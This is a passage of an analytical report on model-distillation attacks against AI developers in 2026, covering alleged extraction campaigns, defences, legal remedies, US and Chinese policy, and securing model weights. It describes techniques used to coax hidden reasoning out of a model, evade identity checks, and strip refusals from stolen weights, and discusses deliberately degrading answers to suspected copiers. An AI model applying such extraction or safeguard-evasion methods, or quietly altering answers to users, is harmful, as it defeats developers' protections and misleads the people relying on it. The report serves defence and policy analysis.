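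Language models usually return only text, so the copier fine-tunes its own model to predict the original's answers token by token. Two good answers rarely match word for word, so copiers judge the copy by comparing its scores with the original's on coding or mathematics tests. They can also have the original score many answers written by the copy, then train the copy further to favor the kind of answer that scored well.

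### Recovering parameters and copying abilities

Early research on extraction aimed at the parameters themselves. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked commercial services that returned probabilities. One of their targets was logistic regression, a simple model in which

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *w* · *x* + *b*

The customer knows the input *x* and receives the probability *p*, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights *w* and *b*. A model with 30 inputs has 31 unknowns, so 31 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

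Large language models have far too many parameters for this, but part of one can still leak. The last layer multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has 2,048 numbers, all possible score lists lie in a space of only 2,048 dimensions, even when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. An attacker who collects enough score lists can count the dimensions and recover the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two older OpenAI models for under $20 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), though the attack did not expose the other layers. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs, the interfaces through which programs query their models, to make the attack harder.

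The disputes of 2026 concern models' abilities, which are harder to protect because they can be copied from the answers a company has to return to its customers. A company can stop returning token scores without most customers noticing.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude, its family of language models, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek, among other things, had Claude grade answers against scoring guides.

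The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
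| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Also relayed customers' requests, and extracted Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude mostly to clean reasoning it had already captured |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude |

The totals cover different periods, so comparing them can mislead. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate and about half of Alibaba's. Some exchanges only served customers or cleaned up earlier results, so the totals don't equal the number of training examples. The rise since February may partly reflect better detection.

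Two other companies reportedly used intermediaries. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors that had logged people's conversations with Claude in other firms' applications. MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect customers' exchanges with those models.

Anthropic's competitors have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Lawfare reported that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models.

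The US government added its own accusations in September in a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

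The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, before GPT-5 (August) and Sonnet 4.5 (September). The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the stated period is still wrong because it ends before GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were released. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. The agencies also allege that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic's report from the same week describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable and says Zhipu gave up.

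Anthropic based its February attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check these attributions without the logs. The count for each company is also less certain because companies shared intermediaries, and some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

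Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September allegations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. The warning neither confirms nor denies that the copying took place.

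### Identity checks and limits on use

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accused companies needed someone else's account or a false identity. If an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a trade that exists to get around such checks. Suppliers sell foreign phone numbers, payment services and fake identity documents. Where a fake isn't enough, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the check in person. Resellers known as transfer stations then pass on requests from many customers and hide where they came from. The checks have evidently not made access expensive, since these resellers can charge 70% to 90% less than the official prices. They can do so partly because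 they use up free trial credits and sell their customers' logs.

Most of the burden of stricter checks would fall on people who aren't copying models. Uren lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among this market's customers. The checks would shut some of them out and require honest users elsewhere to hand over identity documents.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account may send. To copy a model with few accounts, an attacker has to send many requests from each, which a limit prevents. With thousands of accounts, it barely matters. Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer can easily exceed before lunch. (This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the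 two counts cannot be added.)

At its peak, however, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 each. A strict daily limit would have slowed the campaign, but it would also have stopped honest customers whose automated coding agents send hundreds of requests a day.

### Detection across accounts and providers

A single account can look harmless, so defenders look for what accounts have in common. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Prompts can also reveal a campaign. One request for a careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

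The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. They also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to combine what they see, because copiers deliberately spread their requests among providers and switch automatically when one blocks them.

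Bans based on this kind of detection have had limited effect. Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, so a ban on the whole network also cuts off people who weren't copying Claude. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban everything connected to it.

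Classifiers can also block individual requests. Anthropic's wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to Xu's *Anthropic Reports Progress against Distillation*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Even at a rate of 0.1%, if one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches every one, about half of the requests it blocks will be legitimate. It is especially likely to block researchers by mistake, because an experiment that sends thousands of variations of one prompt resembles a copying campaign.

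Anthropic cannot detect a company buying transcripts from a reseller, because the exchanges came from users with genuine questions and the buyer never contacted Claude. Resellers' logs would therefore remain available to anyone trying to copy Claude, even if every campaign to query it directly ended.

### Withholding the reasoning

Recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces help a copier because they show how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. Xu reports an Anthropic experiment using SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. A copy trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

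Withholding the full trace therefore increased the copy's failures by 44%, from 19.6% of tasks to 28.2%. But the copy still solved 71.8% of the tasks, which makes it a capable product. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop a copier from using the model as a grader, because the scores are part of the answer, which the copier can still see.

Copiers have found several ways to get a model's hidden reasoning. Alibaba used a fixed prompt that told Claude to write its reasoning in the visible answer. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. A third tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger attack.

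Claude has no memory between requests, so the customer's software sends the conversation back each time. This includes Claude's reasoning, in a protected form that Claude can read and the customer can't. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this protected reasoning, put it into a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into plain text.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the countermeasure, a change to the company's API. The API now checks that protected reasoning comes back with exactly the instructions, tools and messages that originally preceded it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning removed. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again, so a copier can't move a banned account's saved transcripts to a new account.

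The check also causes problems for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier parts, or change the available tools halfway through, and both now cause errors. Developers can have the old reasoning dropped, but Claude may then produce many more tokens, which they have to pay for. On four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the check covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. This spares existing customers but makes older accounts more valuable to resellers. On the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers all accounts.

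Hiding a model's full reasoning trace also makes it harder for outside researchers to investigate why the model gave a dangerous answer, because a summary may leave out the step that explains it.

### The results Anthropic reported in October

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this reduction is in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

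According to Xu, the company combined preserved thinking with a two-stage classifier and lower usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, customers also pay for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided that the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Repeated guessing, like the experiment with 12,000 techniques, therefore costs money even when it fails, as does a legitimate request that the classifier blocks by mistake.

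This is the best evidence so far that technical measures can work on a large scale, but Anthropic is measuring its own defences and can count only the extraction it detects. A fall in reasoning tokens is also weak evidence about copiers who collect final answers or buy transcripts. Some copiers may have moved to another supplier. When Fable's safeguards got in its way, Zhipu had already switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged those models' protections weaker.

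The defences also cost Anthropic what it calls meaningful revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A developer that does nothing keeps that revenue, while its competitors bear part of the damage from copying. Governments therefore have a reason to encourage common defences instead of relying on each company's self-interest.

### Watermarks that survive in a copy

A watermark does not prevent copying, but it may help to prove it afterwards. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours words from the "green" half. Readers don't notice. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, and the owner can test for it by counting green tokens in the suspect's output. With *G* green tokens among *T*, the strength of the evidence in standard deviations is

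*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, *z* is 4. A model not trained on watermarked text would score that high by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that training a model on watermarked text leaves traces of the watermark in the model. With access to the suspect model's weights, they could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

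A copier can weaken the watermark by having a different model paraphrase the text before training. Computer code, a main target of the 2026 campaigns, is also harder to watermark because often only one next token is correct. A positive test shows that a model learned from watermarked text, but not how its developer got that text. People post chatbot answers online, so a company could collect some watermarked text in an ordinary web crawl. Watermarking has little effect on honest users, mainly a slight restriction on the model's word choice.

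### Altering answers for suspected copiers

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers, so that the harvested data is worth less. A company might leave out useful steps, give a weaker solution or add small errors, in effect poisoning the copier's training data. The copier may carry on collecting these slightly worse answers, whereas an error message would alert them to try another account.

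The agencies report that copiers already run elaborate quality checks to detect countermeasures. Copiers can check code easily by running it and discarding whatever fails. Altered answers are more likely to get through where quality is a matter of judgement, as in legal writing.

This defence carries the greatest risk for honest users. A customer whose request is wrongly blocked sees an error and can complain, but a customer who gets a subtly altered answer may act on it. If Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, any altered answers would also have reached people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model and had no part in any copying. Researchers who test models could publish false results without knowing the answers had been altered.

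A company could reduce these risks by altering only the style and detail of the reasoning, never the facts, and by not altering answers on subjects such as medicine. It could also offer researchers registered accounts that never receive altered answers. For most suspected copying, openly refusing to answer is safer than altering the answer.

### How much a copier gains

US government statements differ on how much distillation contributes. The three agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said copiers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models but can make similar models and sell them for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal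 AI secrets* (2026) also reports his view that the copies' abilities may not hold up over time.

Early experiments supported the sceptics. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and tests showed little improvement on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

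Reasoning traces changed this. The *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, which it could do without anyone's permission because R1 was its own model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it extensively by trial and error, without a teacher.

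Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, training on fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected produced significant gains. It also found that a copy can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that contain little about either, without acquiring the original's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it is asking governments to act against the copiers, but DeepSeek's published result also suggests that training on a good model's outputs helps significantly.

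Distillation still can't replace the rest of the work of building a model. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would come to 151 billion tokens, about 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model. A copier needs its own capable base model and the chips and engineers to build it. Harvested data mainly saves time and money in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good data has a large effect. Only the accused companies can measure that saving for their own models, by training the same base model with and without the harvested data.

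If defences had cut Alibaba's exchanges by 99%, the top of the range Anthropic reported for reasoning tokens, about 1.5 million would have remained, which is still more than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

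## Legal action against unauthorised copying

Technical defences make copying slower and more expensive, but they don't compensate the developer or punish the copier. Anthropic's head of national security policy described distillation by Chinese companies as "extracting the most valuable IP from the models" (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). But intellectual property law consists of specific rights, and it is hard to identify which one a copier infringes.

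Suppose a company in China opens accounts with an American developer under false names, collects millions of answers from the developer's model and trains its own model on them. None of the rulings discussed here involves these exact facts, so the developer would have to argue by analogy from cases about scraped websites, insurance quotes and two-way radios.

### Breach of contract

The developer must prove that the copier accepted its terms and broke them, and that the breach caused a loss. The breach is easy to prove if the terms forbid using the model's answers to train competing models, as leading developers' terms generally do.

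It is harder to prove that the copier accepted the contract. A contract ordinarily binds only the people who agreed to it and those they acted for, and the account holder may be a reseller or someone an agent paid to pass the identity check. The developer would therefore have to trace each account to the copier. In July 2026 Anthropic said it was closing millions of accounts a week, far too many to investigate individually for a trial.

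Proving a loss may be the hardest part of a contract claim. Contract damages normally put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If a copier in an unsupported country had obeyed the terms, it would have bought nothing, and the developer would have earned less than it did. The developer could claim for customers who left for the cheaper copy, but would have to show that they left because of the harvested answers.

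American copyright law can also block contract claims against copying. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed X's claims over the scraping of public posts because X was trying to create its own version of copyright by contract. An AI developer could argue that its case is different because its terms protect a restricted, paid service. EU law is more favourable to claimants. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the database directive did not prevent Ryanair from using a contract to restrict the reuse of unprotected flight data.

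### Copyright in the answers

To succeed in a copyright claim, a developer must own the copyright in its model's answers and show that the copier reproduced protected expression. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) explains that the developer is unlikely to own the copyright because US law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026. Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour, and copyright doesn't protect methods of operation or functional processes.

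A model's answer may contain some human expression if a person wrote a detailed prompt, but that person is usually the developer's customer. Developers' terms also commonly assign any rights in the answers to the customer.

EU law protects only an author's own intellectual creation, which leads to much the same result. Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI output. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture, but it treated the user who had chosen the prompts and settings as the author. That reasoning would not help a developer if the person copying its model wrote the prompts.

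If the developer could overcome the authorship problem, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* would be a useful precedent. In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware rejected Ross's fair-use defence for training a competing legal research tool on case summaries written by Thomson Reuters' human editors. Ross appealed the ruling.

### Trade secrets

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the developer must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the copier acquired it by improper means. The false names help prove the last point because misrepresentation is an improper means, while reverse engineering on its own is not.

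It is less clear what the trade secret would be. The weights are secret, but the copier never gets them, and the developer itself gives the model's answers to users. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, since developers withhold it and copiers have to trick the model into revealing it.

A developer could also argue that millions of answers together reveal something that no single answer does. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that taking a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website could misappropriate the database behind them, even though anyone could look up individual quotes. But those quotes came from an existing database, whereas a language model composes new text.

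In the closest American lawsuit, filed in 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot for doctors, sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway used another person's professional identifier to get access, then sent prompts designed to expose the chatbot's hidden instructions. A short set of instructions is much easier to describe to a court as a secret than a model's general ability to write code.

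The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows people to discover a secret by observing, studying or testing a product available to the public, which arguably includes a chatbot that anyone can query. But the directive also prohibits acquiring secrets through conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. A developer whose model was copied through false accounts would therefore have to argue that using those accounts was such conduct.

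Trade-secret law has a large advantage over contract law because damages can include the copier's profits. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an American appeals court upheld more than $400 million in trade-secret damages against a Chinese radio maker, including for sales outside the United States. Motorola had sued seven years earlier, in 2017. If a case over a copied AI model took as long, the model would be obsolete well before the appeal was decided.

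### Computer-misuse law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and obtains information. A private claimant must usually also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Staff time spent investigating the intrusion counts towards this loss, so a large campaign would easily reach that amount.

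Authorisation is the difficult element of a claim under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was allowed to use a database did not violate the Act by searching it for a forbidden purpose. By that reasoning, a customer with valid access to a model does not violate the Act by training another model on its answers.

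Banning a copier strengthens the developer's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a company liable because it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter and evaded blocks on its internet addresses. A developer probably has its best claim in an American court if it sends the copier a similar letter and then catches it using new accounts, but it can't send the letter unless it knows who is behind the accounts.

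A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires EU countries to criminalise intentional, unauthorised access to such systems when the intruder overcomes a security measure. Using false documents to pass an identity check may count as overcoming a security measure, but merely breaching the terms of service would not.

### Enforcing a judgment, or suing in China

To prove that the company trained on its model's answers, the developer would want the company's training records. If those records are stored in China, the country's Data Security Law forbids giving them to a foreign court without official approval. An American judge can penalise a defendant for withholding evidence, but the penalty matters only if the defendant has assets or other interests in the United States. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, is a much easier target than a start-up with no American assets.

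No treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments. They have enforced some on the basis of reciprocity, but the Supreme People's Court's 2021 guidance on foreign judgments excludes intellectual property and unfair competition cases. China has judicial treaties with some EU countries, including France and Italy, so a French judgment may be easier to enforce there than an American one. An arbitration award is usually easier to enforce than either, because China belongs to the New York Convention, but arbitration requires proof that the copier agreed to the terms.

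The developer could instead sue in China, where the law is more promising than its reputation suggests. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court publicised a ruling that protected a model's structure and parameters under unfair-competition law. Douyin, the company behind China's version of TikTok, had sued a rival over a model that turns photographs into comic-style pictures, and the two models' internals were nearly identical. A developer could not offer that kind of proof against a distilled model, which has its own weights.

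A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect in China on 15 October 2025. It forbids businesses to use fraud or circumvent technical controls to obtain or use data that a competitor lawfully holds. This wording fits the use of false accounts better than any of the American statutes. The developer would still have to persuade the court that newly generated answers are data it "holds", and that the copying harmed competition in a market where the developer may not sell.

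### What the US government has done

Because private claims are uncertain, American developers have turned to the government. In NSTM-4, a memorandum signed on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused entities mainly in China of "[l]everaging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. According to Just Security, the memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold copiers accountable. Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet, reports that the memorandum also describes the computer-fraud and trade-secret statutes as inadequate against large-scale extraction.

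The government has since increased the pressure without imposing penalties. In June the president directed the military and intelligence agencies to protect advanced models from theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. In July the White House publicly accused Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

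| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Commits agencies to share information and consider penalties | Policy since April; binds no company |
| H.R. 8283 | Public list of copiers, Entity List review, optional asset freezes | Approved in committee; not law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary NIST standards against distillation attacks | Proposed in October; not law |
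| Entity List action over distillation | Restricts American exports to the company | No listing reported |

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would go furthest. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the copier also gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries.

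Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to identify the foreign copiers and the resellers who supply their accounts. It would publish the copiers' names for up to five years, and the president could freeze their American assets. The bill may not cover a company that buys transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, because it never queries the model.

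Within 210 days, a committee of government agencies would vote on adding companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. Read literally, this clause covers only companies identified after the first assessment, not those the assessment names. If the assessment took the full 180 days, only 30 would remain to identify such companies before the vote. The wording may be a mistake, but it may not matter much because the department can already add companies to the list.

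The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) confirms that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and estimates that it would cost $35 million through 2031 and affect very few companies. In June its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, changed to put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment and the list. However, the entry under Huizenga's name in the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments concerns missile technology. The defence bill's text of 8 December contains three other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). A related provision could still be elsewhere in the defence bill, which has nine divisions.

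The AI Cyber Defense Act would take a gentler approach by having NIST write voluntary standards for stopping distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by October. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to do so. That month the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China also recommended penalties for illicit extraction.

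Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List would not stop it from copying models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 over alleged help to China's military, yet Anthropic accuses it and other companies of copying Claude in the summer of 2026. The list restricts what Americans may send to a company, but a false account hides that the company is the recipient. A listing can still make it harder for the company to get the chips needed to train on the harvested answers. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which supports the bill, makes a related argument that distillation helps China get around chip controls.

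Clarifying antitrust law might achieve more at lower cost, and it doesn't depend on anyone in China. Developers could spot coordinated accounts sooner by sharing information, but Just Security explains that their lawyers worry about doing so with competitors. It proposes a joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, followed by a statutory exemption.

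### Objections to the American approach

Critics of H.R. 8283 object that it lets private companies decide what counts as an attack. Sun Media points out that terms of service are an unclear basis for federal sanctions because they differ between companies and can change at any time. A supporter could reply that the bill also requires intent to build or improve another model, and that the asset freezes are optional. But one of the bill's definitions of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, wherever they are based. A German start-up that, under its own name, trained a small model on a chatbot's answers could qualify if the chatbot's terms forbade it.

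The experts cited by Sun Media would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This requirement would still cover most of the campaigns reported in 2026 and leave ordinary breaches of contract to the civil courts.

The same critics consider the evidence for public naming too thin. The bill sets no standard of proof for the list and provides no appeal. The government would also depend heavily on logs from the companies that made the accusations. Just Security replies that the required assessment and reports to Congress would reveal more than existing sanctions do, since those often rest on classified files. This is a fair point about Congress, but a company on the list might never see the evidence against it. The critics propose a public summary for each name, which would help outsiders catch errors like the impossible dates in the agencies' September advisory. The bill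 would make such summaries difficult, because it forbids publishing a developer's confidential information without permission.

H.R. 8283 could also affect researchers who use distillation. The bill calls authorised distillation a legitimate research method and applies only to attacks on closed models, but distillation is "authorised" only if the developer's terms allow it. A university outside the United States that trains a model on a chatbot's answers to study how biases spread could break those terms without competing with anyone. An explicit exemption for published research would solve this, although a copier might then present its work as research. Requiring proof of fraud would protect honest researchers without asking officials to judge what counts as research.

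Sanctions would also affect American companies that use Chinese models. Just Security expects that cloud providers would have to screen customers more, and that asset freezes would raise hard questions for companies with products built on openly released Chinese models. It recommends licences and transition periods. It also argues that optional sanctions give the president bargaining power. Sceptics doubt that Washington will follow through, given its record on Chinese theft of intellectual property.

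*The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) accuses the government of inconsistency. On 1 September the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the New York Times and other publishers, arguing that training on copyrighted text was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use. Eight days later, the security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' answers. In one respect, the publishers have a stronger claim to their articles than the American companies have to their models' answers, because the articles have human authors.

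The government's best reply is that how a company obtains material is separate from whether it may train on it. American case law supports this distinction. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a federal judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. By the same reasoning, the government can defend training on material while condemning the use of false identities to obtain it.

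However, this reply doesn't justify punishing companies merely for breaking terms of service. Many websites' terms forbid scraping, and if American developers can acceptably ignore them when gathering training data, it is hard to see why ignoring a chatbot's terms should lead to sanctions. Limiting H.R. 8283 to fraud would therefore remove most of the inconsistency, as well as the problem with private definitions.

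### China's response

China already has the legal means to carry out the countermeasures it has threatened. Its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allows the government to freeze the assets of foreigners involved in measures against Chinese companies, and allows those companies to sue anyone who helps carry them out. An American cloud provider operating in China could be penalised in the United States for serving a sanctioned developer and sued in China for refusing.

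On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that exporters would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

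The draft would do little against model extraction, because it doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign rival could query a restricted Chinese model from abroad and train on its answers without anyone applying for a licence. The controls could matter more to American companies that rely on new Chinese models, because a developer that needs a licence to deploy its next model abroad may release it later or only in China.

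## Keeping model weights and training data confidential

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself without having to build a base model or send queries, while a company that trains on the model's answers gets an imitation. Weights can also reveal information about the people whose records were used in training. Securing the weights file helps protect against theft, but the model's answers to users can still reveal training data.

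### Why one stolen file is enough

Identity checks, usage limits, classifiers and logs run on the developer's servers. A thief who loads the weights onto other machines avoids them. The thief can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't update or recall the stolen copy.

Running a model costs far less than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens costs less than half a cent. Someone who steals a model's weights also needs its architecture, but may be able to infer that from the structure of the weights.

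RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and in March 2023 it appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both developers had given outsiders a copy, so neither leak required a break-in.

### Keeping the file in place

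RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and storming the building. Strong protection against one does little against the others, and a thief can bypass all the protections by taking a forgotten copy. A developer therefore has to start by finding every copy and reducing their number. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

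Fewer people should also have access to the weights, though the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Software with a restricted interface can ease this conflict by letting staff run experiments on a model without reading the weights file, which most of them don't need to do.

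Limits on outgoing data use the fact that weights are much bigger than answers. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, so the file is one terabyte. A fast data-centre link of 100 gigabits per second could carry it away in 80 seconds. But a system that writes 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out only 0.4 megabytes a second. If hardware capped the traffic at that rate, the theft would take

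10¹² bytes / 400,000 bytes per second = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

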